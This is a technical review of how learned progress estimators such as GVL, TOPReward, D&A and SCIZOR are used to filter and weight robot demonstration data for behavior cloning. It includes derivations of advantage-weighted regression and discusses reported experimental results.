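# Using learned progress estimates to filter demonstrations and weight imitation learning

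## How an estimate of progress becomes a training weight

Imitation learning trains a robot or software agent on recordings of someone else doing the task, called demonstrations. For robot arms, these mostly come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot with a device such as hand controllers or a headset. In behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a neural network called the policy receives the robot's camera and joint-sensor readings from a given moment, and training adjusts the network until its output matches the action the operator took at that moment. A progress estimator is a second model that takes a recording, usually with an instruction such as "fold the towel", and outputs a number for how much of the task is complete. Robotics researchers use these numbers to decide which recorded actions a policy should copy and how much each one should count.

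*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the standard objective of behavior cloning: choose the policy π that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions,

L(π) = − Σ log π(a|o),

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs of an observation o and an action a. Every recorded action counts the same. Half a second spent waiting for a slow video feed carries as much weight as half a second spent closing the gripper.

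### Why demonstrations contain pauses and retries

An operator who could do the task by hand without thinking may still record a clumsy demonstration. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes how this happens in an ordinary grasp. The operator's video lags behind the arm, so the operator notices an overshoot only after it has happened, stops, waits for the video to catch up, and moves back. The grasp succeeds, so the recording enters the dataset as a success, including the pause and the correction.

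Awkward controls also make demonstrations longer. The same team timed operators who picked an item off the floor and placed it on a table behind the robot. The median attempt took 35.7 seconds when operators controlled every body part with the hand controllers. It took 16.7 seconds when an automatic module controlled the waist and the operator's headset controlled the base and head, so the original interface accounted for more than half of the original time.

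The operator's skill matters as well. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, counted events in robomimic, a public dataset of simulated tasks. In one task, the operator places a square nut on a rod. Two experienced operators each had to grasp the nut again in 1 of 50 demonstrations, while two inexperienced operators had to do so in 10 of 50 and 9 of 50.

Cloned policies reproduce all this. When Guo and colleagues trained on 100 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair, the policies regrasped in 27% of trials and stood still for an average of 22% of the trial. With the experienced pair, the figures were 9% and 8%. The people had paused for 2 to 11% of the time, so the policies paused more than the people did, though the policies' figures include failed trials, which run to the 100-second limit. The Maniformer team tested the effect directly on a block-moving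 task by replacing up to 80% of the clean demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours. The policy smoothed out more than half of the extra jerkiness, but it still followed the detours, keeping about 90% of the extra path length, and took 29% longer to finish.

### Progress and progress gain

Progress is usually defined as a value between 0 and 1. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets the start of the task at 0 and the finished task at 1, and gives frame t of an expert recording of length T the value t/T. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of progress estimators, lists other designs. Some models score a single image, some use the recent history, and some output the change in progress between two images instead of a score.

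For training a policy the change is what counts. Modern policies predict an action chunk, a short run of consecutive actions, often about a second long. If V(o) is the estimated progress at observation o and the chunk lasts H time steps, the progress gain over the chunk is

g = V(o at time t+H) − V(o at time t).

A positive gain means that the task moved forward, a gain near zero that it stalled, and a negative gain that it went backwards.

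If the training labels are t/T, a ten-second recording with a three-second pause in the middle has labels that rise by 0.1 every second, even during the pause. An estimator that reproduced these labels exactly would give every one-second chunk the same gain, so the gains would be useless for telling chunks apart. The method works because the estimator can't reproduce the labels. Frames from the pause look like each other and like frames from other recordings without a pause, so the best prediction for all of them is roughly one average value, and estimated progress stays roughly flat during the pause.

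So a better fit to the labels need not mean better weights. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about the whole field, that a reward can improve a policy without tracking progress faithfully and an accurate estimator can still be unsuitable for control. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three progress estimators and found that they tracked elapsed time but mostly missed mistakes. On clean successful recordings, their scores correlated with the true time order at 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. On recordings with a mistake and a retry, they scored the moments before the mistake above the moment of the retry in only 9 to 33% of cases.

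### Four ways to use a gain

The simplest rule is a hard threshold, which keeps a chunk if its gain is high enough and deletes it otherwise. Deleting a chunk is the same as giving it weight zero in the training loss. *Grana* (2026) uses a slightly softer rule with two thresholds and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.

A bounded weight varies smoothly between two limits. Qin and colleagues compute the mean m and the standard deviation s of all gains in the dataset and set

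w = (g − (m − 2s)) / 4s, cut off below 0 and above 1.

A chunk with an average gain gets a weight of 0.5. A chunk whose gain is two standard deviations above average gets the full weight of 1, and one whose gain is two below gets 0. The weighted loss is then divided by the sum of the weights, as in *Grana*, so only the weights' relative sizes matter.

Ma and colleagues multiply the loss of each action by exp(τ·g), where g is the gain and the constant τ sets how sharply the weight responds to it. An exponential weight never reaches zero, but it has no upper limit, so a chunk with a large gain can dominate a training batch.

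The remaining option is to leave the loss unchanged and give the policy an extra input that marks each action as good or bad. At run time, the robot's operator sets this input to "good". *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses this method.

The rules treat the same chunk quite differently. The table applies them to an invented dataset in which the mean and standard deviation of the gains are both 0.02.

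| Gain over the chunk | Hard threshold at 0 | Bounded weight | Exponential weight, τ = 50 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.04 | 1 | 0.75 | 7.4 | good |
| +0.02 (average) | 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | good |
| 0 (stalled) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | bad |
| −0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | bad |

The threshold rule discards a stalled chunk, while the bounded rule gives it half the weight of an average one. Whether keeping that weight is a defect depends on how useful the stalled data is, and it can be very useful. Guo and colleagues compared policies trained on nut-placing demonstrations from inexperienced operators with policies trained on demonstrations from two experienced ones. When each trial had to finish within 25 seconds, matching the same success rate took 1.55 times as many of the inexperienced operators' demonstrations. With 100 seconds allowed, the ratio fell to 1.11, so most of the "bad" data was merely slow.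 On a second task, moving a can between bins, the ratio stayed at 1.61 even with the longer limit, so speed did not explain all of the difference there.

### Where the exponential comes from

The exponential weight is the solution to a small optimisation problem from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a numerical reward. Amin and colleagues justify their good/bad label with a closely related result from the same field.

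*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) shows that learning motor commands for a robot arm can be reduced to a regression that weights each tried action in proportion to a transformed version of its reward. The aim was to avoid random search, which can be dangerous on a physical machine. The derivation uses expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between computing weights and refitting the model. It does not compare actions with what is normal for the situation, and it has no penalty for drifting away from the data.

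Later versions add both. Write μ(a|o) for the data policy, meaning how often the operators took action a when they faced observation o. Write A(o,a) for the advantage: how much better action a is than the average action of the data policy from the same observation, counting all the reward that follows. At each observation, look for the new policy π that maximises

Σ π(a|o)·A(o,a) − β·Σ π(a|o)·log( π(a|o) / μ(a|o) ),

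with both sums running over the possible actions. The first sum is the expected advantage. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from the data policy, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty matters because A describes what happens when the operators carry on afterwards as usual, and recordings are a poor guide to behavior very unlike theirs.

To solve this, take the derivative with respect to π(a|o) for one action and set it to zero, with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

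A(o,a) − β·log( π(a|o) / μ(a|o) ) − β − λ = 0.

Rearranging gives

π(a|o) = μ(a|o)·exp( A(o,a)/β ) / Z(o),

where Z(o) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy under the penalty is the data policy with each action's probability multiplied by the exponential of its advantage. A very large β returns plain copying, and a very small one puts nearly all the probability on the best action in the data.

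That formula describes a target, and a network still has to learn it. Minimising the KL divergence from the target to the network's policy amounts to maximising the average of log π(a|o) over actions drawn from the target. Drawing from the target is the same as drawing from the recordings and weighting each draw by exp(A/β)/Z(o). Leave out Z(o), which depends only on the observation, and the training rule is

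maximise the average over the recordings of exp( A(o,a)/β )·log π(a|o).

This is behavior cloning with a weight on each term. Nobody can write down μ(a|o), the probability that a human operator would take action a given observation o, but the rule doesn't require its value.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues published this rule in 2018 in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*. They used it to learn from stored records without a simulator, in their case human replays of a mobile game. Their β multiplies the advantage, so β = 0 is plain cloning. On the driving simulator TORCS, raising β from 0 to 1 increased the total reward per episode from 2,710 to 9,492. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) gave the method its common name in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* and derived it from a limit on the KL divergence. They estimated the advantage as the observed return minus a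 learned baseline, the expected return from that state. On fixed datasets with no new trials, their policies matched or beat the ones that had produced the data.

Wang and colleagues also proved a result that supports other weighting rules. If a new policy adjusts the data policy's probabilities by any rule that increases with the true advantage, it does at least as well as the data policy from every state. The exponential is one such rule, and they give a clipped linear weight that stays slightly above zero as another. The guarantee depends on the advantages being correct.

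### When a gain is an advantage, and when it isn't

A progress gain is a difference of two estimates, and Ma and colleagues put it straight into the exponent where the advantage belongs. There is a case in which this is exactly justified. Amin and colleagues define the reward as −1 for every time step until success, so the value of a state is minus the number of steps still to go. Scale that by a fixed maximum length L and call progress one minus the expected remaining share:

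V(o) = 1 − (expected steps left from o) / L.

If the operators carry on as usual for H steps, the expected number of steps left drops by H, so the average gain is H/L from every state, provided that the task neither ends nor fails within the chunk. The advantage of a chunk is then its expected gain minus H/L. If all chunks have the same length, subtracting H/L multiplies every exponential weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by their total.

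Estimators that output a percentage of the task rarely meet this condition. Suppose that reaching for a plug gains 0.05 per chunk and slowly lining it up with the socket gains 0.005, because the estimator attributes most of the visible change to the reach. Every aligning action is then poor relative to the whole dataset, even though half of them are good relative to the other things an operator does while aligning. The advantage corrects for this by subtracting the average for the situation, but the raw gain does not. A threshold of 0.01 on the raw gain would delete the whole alignment phase from the data, including its best examples.

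Chance causes a different error. The advantage is an average over everything that might follow an action, while a recording contains one outcome. Suppose action A always gains 0.02, and action B gains 0.06 or loses 0.04 with equal odds, for an average of 0.01. A is better, and a hard threshold at zero gives it more weight, with an average of 1 for A and 0.5 for B. The bounded rule in the table gives both an average of 0.5. The exponential with τ = 50 gives A a weight of 2.7 and B an average weight of 10.1, because B's lucky outcomes get such large weights. Random error in the estimator's scores has the same effect. Wang and colleagues also used single recorded outcomes and got good results, so the problem isn't fatal, but it gets worse as the weighting gets sharper.

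Some useful steps can also look like lost progress. For example, a block sits crookedly in the gripper and will probably fall. If the true value of this state is 0.30 and the value of an empty gripper above the block is 0.35, letting go is a gain of 0.05. An estimator that gives any held block a value of 0.50 would score the same release as a loss of 0.15. The error comes from giving the bad grasp the value of a good one, not from the subtraction, but it appears in the score for the release, which corrects the bad grasp.

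Qin and colleagues address that failure. People mark the moment each correction starts, and the estimator learns to score that moment below what came before and after. Trained on 30 annotated recordings per task, it scored the earlier state above the retry in 74% of cases. Across four real-robot tasks, with 20 trials per task, policies averaged 80% success with weights from this estimator, 63% with weights from an ordinary progress estimator, and 41% with plain cloning. Weights can clearly help even when they come from the ordinary estimator, which still has this failure.

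Like retries, moving to get a better view can be useful even though it shows no progress. In the Maniformer experiments, a block was placed outside the robot's initial view, and operators leaned the robot over to look before choosing an arm. Nothing on the table moves during the lean. Policies trained on these demonstrations chose the correct arm in all 30 trials, while policies trained without the looking motion chose correctly about half the time, which is chance.

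### What a weighted policy learns

The effect of any of these weights on the policy follows from a short calculation. Fix one observation o. Let μ(a|o) again be the share of recordings in which the operators took action a there, and let w(o,a) be the average weight of those recordings. Weighted cloning then maximises

Σ μ(a|o)·w(o,a)·log π(a|o)

over the policies whose probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero makes μ(a|o)·w(o,a)/π(a|o) the same number for every action, and hence

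π(a|o) = μ(a|o)·w(o,a) / Σ μ(a′|o)·w(o,a′).

The learned frequency of an action is proportional to its frequency in the data times its mean weight. This holds for any weights, including wrong ones. Setting w = exp(A/β) gives the formula derived above.

In the recordings of the crooked block, operators let go and regrasped 40% of the time and carried on 60% of the time. If regrasping is the right action but the estimator gives it a weight of 0.2 and carrying on a weight of 1, the regrasp ends up with 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and carrying on with 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. The policy then regrasps with probability 0.08/0.68, or about 12%. If the situation stays the same and the policy draws a new chunk every second, the expected wait for a regrasp rises from 2.5 seconds without weighting to 8.5 seconds with it, and with a weight of 0 the policy would never regrasp.

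The formula limits one kind of damage from wrong estimates. An action that never occurs in the data has μ = 0, so its probability stays zero whatever its weight. By contrast, methods that search for the action with the highest estimated value can choose one nobody ever tried because its value is overestimated. Peng and colleagues say their method copes well with fixed datasets partly because the policy trains only on observed actions. Researchers have tested this robustness by training offline on deliberately wrong rewards. The protection is exact only for a policy that can represent any mixture of actions. A simpler policy may average two good motor commands into a bad one, as Peters and Schaal warned, but plain cloning has the same flaw.

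There is no limit on the effect of an error in the other direction. It can remove the only action that would have rescued the robot, and the less often operators recorded that action, the smaller the error needed to remove it.

If every action in a situation gets the same low weight, the weight cancels out. With 0.2 on both options above, the shares go back to 40% and 60%. Wang and colleagues show that the omitted Z(o) cancels in the same way, so it changes only how much each state counts in training, not the target within the state. The missing baseline from the previous section is also a shared factor, at least for exponential weights. A low score for a whole phase of the task therefore wouldn't change what an ideal learner does, as long as the score isn't zero. At zero the formula becomes 0/0, so the data no longer specifies a target for that situation, and the policy does whatever it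 learned in situations that look similar.

Real networks have limited capacity and training time, so they fit the states that contribute most to the loss at the expense of the rest. Removing the baseline multiplies all weights in a state by a common factor. This shouldn't affect an ideal learner, but in Peng and colleagues' experiments it noticeably hurt the learned policies. (They also cap very large weights, which may account for part of the damage.) A low progress weight on a stretch of pure hesitation frees capacity for the rest of the task, but a low weight on the few recordings of a half-dropped block means that the network learns that situation badly, even if every operator in the data did the right thing there.

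All of this happens before the robot moves. When a policy learns by trial, it tries the actions that the estimator wrongly favours, and their failures are recorded. Training on a fixed set of recordings produces no such record. The training loss can't replace it, because the loss is weighted by the estimator's own scores, and a policy that has lost its regrasp will still fit the weighted data very well. *Physical AI* warns that even in ordinary cloning, low imitation error doesn't guarantee success on the robot, and it calls for full-task rollouts, in which the trained policy itself acts. Rollouts come after the weights have been used in training, if at all, so an estimator that marks down the wrong action can go unnoticed until then.

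## GVL: weights from a general vision-language model

In November 2024, Ma and colleagues at Google DeepMind published Generative Value Learning (GVL), which prompts a vision-language model for progress estimates, so no estimator has to be trained. A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text, and it has already learned from the internet what a folded dress or a closed laptop looks like. The team used the estimates to compare datasets, discard failed recordings and weight individual actions with the exponential rule. On two of the seven real tasks where they tried the weighting, the weighted policy did worse than plain cloning.

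### Shuffling the frames

Ma and colleagues found that when a vision-language model is shown a video with its frames in order and asked for a completion percentage for each one, the percentages rise steadily from start to finish, whatever the robot did. They suspect that the models, which learned from videos with the frames in order, estimate progress from a frame's position instead of what it shows. A robot that drops a cup halfway through and never picks it up gets much the same curve as one that succeeds.

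GVL removes the shortcut by shuffling the frames. The prompt starts with the first frame of the recording, labeled as 0% progress. The other frames follow in random order, about 30 in all, and the model writes a short description and a whole-number percentage for each. A program then puts the percentages back into time order. The first frame has to stay in place because many robot videos look plausible in reverse. For example, a video of a cup being put on a shelf looks like a cup being taken off it when played backward.

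The model needs all the frames together to estimate progress well. Ma and colleagues tested this on part of RT-1, a large dataset of robot-arm demonstrations. The rank correlation between estimated progress and time was 0.74 with GVL, which gives the model all the frames at once, and −0.08 when they asked about each frame separately.

Including examples in the prompt helps too. On 250 household tasks for ALOHA, a teleoperated robot with two arms, the median correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.37 when the prompt included the frames of one other demonstration with their correct percentages. Videos of a person doing the task by hand also worked as examples.

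Shuffling the frames also makes the model's progress estimates depend on the instruction. Ma and colleagues paired videos of 13 tasks with each of the 13 instructions. With shuffled frames, the matching instruction gave the highest correlation for 9 of the 13 tasks. Even the wrong instructions gave a high correlation when the frames were in order.

### Value-order correlation

Ma and colleagues call this measure value-order correlation (VOC). Rank the frames by estimated progress, rank them again by time, and compute the rank correlation between the two. If there are n frames without ties and d is the difference between a frame's two ranks, then

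VOC = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

VOC is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an exact reversal. If five frames have estimates of 0, 30, 20, 60 and 100, one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, so Σd² = 2 and VOC = 0.9.

The measure needs no labels or robot trials, so it is easy to compute on thousands of recordings. But it does not reflect the size of the gains. Estimates of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 score a perfect 1, but an exponential weight would put almost all the emphasis on the last step.

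A low VOC can also come from either a poor estimator or a flawed recording, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which. If the recording is known to be a smooth expert demonstration, the estimator is at fault. A low score from an estimator known to be good probably reflects a problem in the recording, because pauses and retries produce similar-looking frames at different times. Ma and colleagues use VOC to assess both estimators and recordings. They add that it is poorly suited to tasks like stirring or wiping, since the frames of a repeated motion have no unique order.

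### Ranking datasets and discarding failures

Open X-Embodiment is a collection of 50 academic robot datasets. Ma and colleagues took 20 recordings from each and averaged their VOC. RT-1 and Bridge, both teleoperated datasets with fairly fixed cameras, scored 0.74 and 0.51. QT-Opt and RoboNet, whose data came from scripted or random robot motion, scored 0.19 and −0.85.

DROID, a large set of household demonstrations by human operators, scored surprisingly low, at −0.01. In many of its low-scoring recordings, the camera missed the robot's motion or the arm hid the objects. Earlier work had found that removing DROID from a large training mixture improved the resulting policy, so the low rank may be useful. But the score mostly reflects the camera views and is little evidence of how well the operators moved.

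RoboNet's score of −0.85 is hard to trust. An estimator with no information about the order would average about 0, and to average −0.85 it would have to reverse the order almost every time. Ma and colleagues' histograms have a tall bar at exactly −1, which they attribute to refusals and badly formatted answers. For example, seventeen such failures and three zeros would average −0.85. When they replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro with GPT-4o, RoboNet's average rose to 0.24, above QT-Opt's 0.13, while RT-1 stayed near the top at 0.80. The bottom of the ranking seems to depend heavily on which model is used.

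The second use is filtering whole recordings. To get data of mixed quality, the researchers trained a policy on each of six simulated two-armed tasks and ran each policy 1,000 times. About half the runs succeeded. They kept the recordings with a VOC above 0.5. With one example in the prompt, 85% of the recordings they kept were real successes, and they kept 70% of all successes.

The comparison method, SuccessVQA, shows the model the same video and asks whether the task succeeded. Only 33% of the recordings it accepted were successes. (The published figures must be averages over tasks. In a single set with half successes, a filter that accepts 73% of them, as SuccessVQA did, can't have a precision below 42%.)

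Policies cloned from the recordings GVL kept outperformed policies cloned from all the recordings at every threshold tested, from 0 to 0.75, though performance dipped slightly at 0.75, where little data remained. Filtering with SuccessVQA often made the policy worse. Ma and colleagues attribute this to false positives, the failures it accepted as successes, but these can't be the whole explanation because the unfiltered data contains those failures too. A filter does harm when it discards enough successes that failures make up a larger share of the remaining data.

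### Seven tasks on a real robot

The third experiment used real ALOHA demonstrations, all successful but some clumsy. Ma and colleagues trained two versions of a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by removing noise step by step. One version used plain cloning. The other weighted each action's loss by exp(τ·g), where g is the gain GVL estimated with one example in its prompt. They ran ten trials of each policy per task. Some scores are fractions, presumably because partly completed trials earned partial credit.

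| Task | Average VOC | Plain cloning | GVL weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana-handover | 0.73 | 5/10 | 7/10 | +2 |
| fold-dress | 0.66 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 0 |
| close-laptop | 0.59 | 6.5/10 | 9/10 | +2.5 |
| bowl-in-rack | 0.57 | 6/10 | 7/10 | +1 |
| pen-handover | 0.43 | 0/10 | 1.5/10 | +1.5 |
| remove-gears | 0.19 | 7/10 | 4.67/10 | −2.33 |
| open-drawer | 0.09 | 6/10 | 4/10 | −2 |

Weighting helped on four tasks and hurt on the two with the lowest VOC. Ma and colleagues attribute both losses to the overhead camera view that GVL scored. The images didn't have enough resolution to show how far the gears or the drawer had moved, so the progress estimates were noisy.

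Noise in the weights can harm a policy in two ways. If the noise is unrelated to the action, an ideal learner's target stays the same, but the uneven weights waste data. If the noise multiplies each weight by exp(z), where z is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the weighted dataset is about as useful as an unweighted one exp(−s²) times its size, which is 37% for s = 1. If the errors instead depend on what the robot is doing, for example because the arm hides the drawer during certain pulls, the target itself shifts. The table doesn't show which of these happened.

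No single row is conclusive, because two policies with the same 60% success rate would differ by at least two successes in ten trials about half the time. Pooling the tasks gives slightly stronger evidence. Success was 43% with weighting and 65% without it on the two low-VOC tasks, and 63% with weighting and 49% without it on the other five, but each gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error. If VOC were unrelated to the outcome, the two losses would fall on the two lowest-VOC tasks one time in 21.

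The clear correlation that Ma and colleagues see between VOC and improvement comes almost entirely from those two tasks. Among the other five there is no relation. Fold-dress has the second-highest VOC and didn't improve, while pen-handover has the lowest of the five and gained 1.5 points. So the experiment gives some support to the claim that a very poor estimator damages the policy, but it doesn't support the idea that a VOC of 0.7 is better than one of 0.5.

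Still, anyone could have seen the warning before the robot moved by computing the VOC of open-drawer from the recordings. They could then have gone back to plain cloning or tried one of the other three cameras that had filmed the demonstrations. But VOC can only reveal errors that scramble the order of the frames. An estimator that only tracked elapsed time would score a perfect 1, and the ones that Qin and colleagues tested came close to that while missing most mistakes.

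### TOPReward: a probability in place of a percentage

GVL depended on strong commercial models. *OpenGVL* (2025), a public benchmark for the shuffled-frame task, used open models to find faulty recordings in public datasets, but they did much worse than commercial ones on the task itself. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) suggested that open models can process the videos well enough but fail to output consistent numbers.

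TOPReward therefore estimates progress from the model's next-word probabilities instead of having it write numbers. The model receives the video up to time t and a statement that the robot in it completes the task. The score r is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next word. Computing r for longer and longer parts of the video, each starting at the beginning, gives a progress curve. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the average VOC on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment was 0.22 for GVL and 0.87 for TOPReward.

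The method is sensitive to prompt formatting. When Chen and colleagues wrapped the prompt in the usual chat format, Qwen's average VOC on three other datasets fell from 0.95 to 0.50. Google's interface imposes such a format, which may be why GVL still did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring 0.57 against the method's 0.43.

TOPReward also shows the frames in order, which brings back the risk that the model estimates progress from elapsed time alone. Chen and colleagues point out that VOC can't detect this, so they tested the score with wrong instructions. On 150 successful recordings, the average final score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one. Elapsed time can't account for the difference, since the videos were the same length in both cases.

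For training, each step gets the weight

w = min( exp(0.2·(r at this step − r at the previous step)), 2 ).

Because r is a logarithm, the exponential equals the ratio of the two probabilities, raised to the power 0.2. The weight reaches its cap of 2 only if the probability of "True" rises 32-fold in one step, and a 32-fold fall still leaves a weight of 0.5. The weight therefore changes gently, but a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 gets the same weight as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5, so tiny fluctuations early in a task can affect the weights as much as real progress near the end.

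Chen and colleagues tested the weights on six tasks with the SO-100, a small single-arm robot. They collected 50 demonstrations per task and fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model (a large pretrained policy that follows instructions), with and without the weights. They scored each trial by the share of subtasks completed. Over 60 trials, the total rose from 28.7 points with plain cloning to 40.7 with weighting. Placing a doll in a box and picking up a cube both went from 7 to 10 out of 10, and putting a cube in a cup went from 6 to 9. The other three tasks improved by between 0.7 and 1.3 points.

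All six changes are in the same direction, which would happen one time in 64 if the weights had no effect, so these results are better evidence for weighting than the seven ALOHA tasks. They don't show how accurate the estimator has to be, because Chen and colleagues compared the weighted policies only with plain cloning and the pretrained model, not with policies trained on another estimator's weights.

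### GVL with current models

GVL is a prompt, so anyone can run it on a newer model. *Position* (2026), which argues that robot reward models need recordings of bad behavior, ran it on GPT-5 because GPT-5 performed better than Gemini. *RynnValue* (2026) reports scores for a version with GPT-5-mini. Results labeled GVL can therefore come from very different estimators.

In October 2026, Xu, Zheng and colleagues ran GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6-Sol in *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification*. They measured rank correlation with annotated progress instead of time, so an estimator scores higher if its estimates fall when the robot loses progress. On the Video Progress Benchmark, both versions of GVL scored 0.73, close to the 0.77 of NimCritic, a model that Xu and colleagues had trained on more than 800 hours of robot and human video. Filtering and weighting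 matter most for recordings in which the robot loses progress at some point, and on these GVL with GPT-6-Sol scored 0.71 and 0.69 on the two groups of tasks, slightly above NimCritic's 0.66 and 0.67.

On LOOM, their own benchmark of longer tasks, GVL scored 0.73 with Gemini and 0.68 with GPT-6-Sol, against 0.86 for NimCritic. Most other trained estimators scored far lower on both benchmarks, but the comparison favours GVL. The score combines results on normal and time-reversed video, and GVL reuses the same answers for both because it receives the frames shuffled anyway. One trained model, VLAC-CUT, beat GVL on LOOM's normal videos with 0.84, but its combined score was 0 because its estimates for the reversed videos were in the wrong order.

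GVL is much weaker at recognising a finished task. On the Video Progress Benchmark it judged completion correctly 50% of the time with GPT-6-Sol and 47% with Gemini, against 82% for NimCritic. Its accuracy was lowest, at 39 to 43%, on the expert recordings. Most of those probably end in success, in which case GVL often rates a finished task as unfinished. An error in the final percentage does little harm to action weights, which depend on differences within a recording, but it would be a serious problem for anyone using that percentage to decide which whole recordings to keep.

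Google now presents progress estimation as a use for its general models. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) lists it alongside dense value functions, which score every moment of a recording.

### D&A: describing before scoring

Memmel, Yin and colleagues found in *D&A* (November 2026) that general models tend to assume success. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a score at each moment. The model wrote a program that measured how much the pixels changed from one frame to the next, which rewards any movement.

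Their remedy, Describe and Assess (D&A), splits the job between separate calls to a model:

1. One call sees the instruction and the video, and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. Another call sees the video and that list, but not the instruction, and describes what happens in each frame.
3. The last call sees the instruction and the written description. It first spells out what the finished task would look like, then gives each frame a percentage.

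On a public benchmark of unfamiliar tasks, the description and success criterion improved on direct prompting only when used with the list of objects. Direct prompting scored 0.49, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the recordings by quality. The description and criterion scored 0.46 without the list and 0.63 with it. Without the list, the description sometimes left out the object that the task was about.

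Memmel and colleagues also built a harder test, D&A-Bench, with 54 recordings of 14 tasks such as weighing out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans. Half of the recordings are failures. D&A with Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.67 at ranking the recordings, compared with 0.44 for direct prompting of the same model, 0.27 for GVL and 0.24 for TOPReward. But direct prompting had the highest VOC of the six methods compared, 0.96 to D&A's 0.91, so choosing an estimator by VOC would have meant choosing one that was clearly worse at separating good recordings from bad.

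Three robot experiments show how such differences affect a policy. In one, a robot learned by trial and error to put fruit in a bowl. Its starting policy kept grabbing an ice cream cone and succeeded 10% of the time. With D&A's scores as the reward, the success rate reached 100% after about 90 minutes. With TOPReward's scores, it was 5%, because picking up the cone also earned a high reward. New trials don't expose a mistake like this if the same estimator scores them.

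The other two experiments used only recorded data, from a robot with two YAM arms. For the task of moving a red book from a shelf to a gray box, Memmel and colleagues collected 50 good, 50 poor and 50 failed demonstrations. Plain cloning on the good and poor ones succeeded 20% of the time. They then trained on all the data with each action's advantage as an extra input (advantage conditioning). Using advantages from D&A reportedly improved on cloning by 80%. If that means percentage points, as it does for the fruit task, the robot succeeded every time. With the same training method, D&A beat other estimators by 15 points.

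The last experiment tests filtering most directly. Operators recorded 50 good demonstrations of pulling a particular book off a shelf, and 100 in which they nudged or pulled out other books before finishing the task. Memmel and colleagues ranked all action chunks by advantage and trained only on the top 35%. With D&A's scores, successful trials averaged 18.8 seconds, compared with 28.5 for a policy trained on all the data. The policy trained on all the data had a success rate competitive with D&A's, but the policies filtered with scores from TOPReward or from Robometer, an estimator trained on robot data, performed poorly. The data and the filtering rule were the same each time, so whether filtering helped or hurt depended on the scores.

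The set-up suited D&A in two ways. A third of the demonstrations were good, so a cut at 35% was about right, but in an ordinary dataset nobody knows that share in advance. The flaws were also easy to put into words, since the robot was handling the wrong book. D&A typically scores around eight frames and fills in the rest by linear interpolation. In a 30-second recording those frames are more than four seconds apart, so a one-second fumble between two of them gets the same gain as the good movements around it.

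## SCIZOR and PRIME: removing segments that make no progress

*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) works at a finer scale than D&A. It trains a model on the same dataset it cleans, scores two-second segments, and deletes individual transitions (one observation and the action recorded at that moment).

### How SCIZOR scores a segment

The model sees two frames from one recording and guesses how much time passed between them, choosing among five ranges of time, or bins. The recordings supply the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Since the model sees nothing but the two frames, its best guess is the time that operators in this dataset usually take to get from one to the other. SCIZOR treats this guess as the progress made, measured in seconds:

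suboptimality score of a segment = 2 − predicted progress.

A score of 0 means the usual pace, a positive score means lost time, and a negative score means the operator was faster than usual.

SCIZOR then spreads the score over the transitions in the segment, applies a discount, and averages the result with the mean score of the whole recording. It deletes every transition whose final score is above 0.58.

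Take an operator who stops to wait for the video feed. The paper gives neither the size of the discount nor a rule for turning bins into seconds, so suppose that the bins stand for 0.25, 0.75, 1.5, 3 and 6 seconds, that predicted progress is their probability-weighted mean, and that the discount leaves a transition with 90% of the segment's score. The two frames look almost the same, so the model puts 60% on the shortest bin, 30% on the next and 10% on the third:

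predicted progress = 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.525 seconds

segment score = 2 − 0.525 = 1.475

transition score = 0.9 × 1.475 = 1.33.

If the recording averages 0.1, the final score is (1.33 + 0.1)/2 = 0.71, and SCIZOR deletes the transition. If a faster operator made the recording and it averages −0.3, the same pause scores 0.51 and SCIZOR keeps it.

More generally, SCIZOR deletes a transition if its score exceeds 1.16 minus the recording's average score. In a sloppy recording with an average of 0.7, the cutoff is 0.46, so SCIZOR deletes some transitions that are better than that recording's average. It therefore works partly as a filter on whole recordings, even though it deletes individual transitions.

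SCIZOR's score compares the elapsed time with the usual time for the same change, so an alignment that everyone does slowly should score about 0. This avoids the plug-and-socket problem, in which a threshold on the raw gain deletes a slow phase. If the model's predictions are accurate, the score is roughly the advantage with its sign reversed.

### What deletion did to the policies

SCIZOR also uses a separate filter to delete transitions whose observations and actions together closely resemble others in the dataset. With both filters, success rates rose by 5.4 percentage points on robomimic, 8.1 on Open X-Embodiment and 32.9 on Sirius-Fleet, a real-robot dataset collected while people supervised a policy and took over when necessary. The filters removed only 7.9% of the Sirius-Fleet data, so a small share of bad transitions seems to have lowered success rates considerably there.

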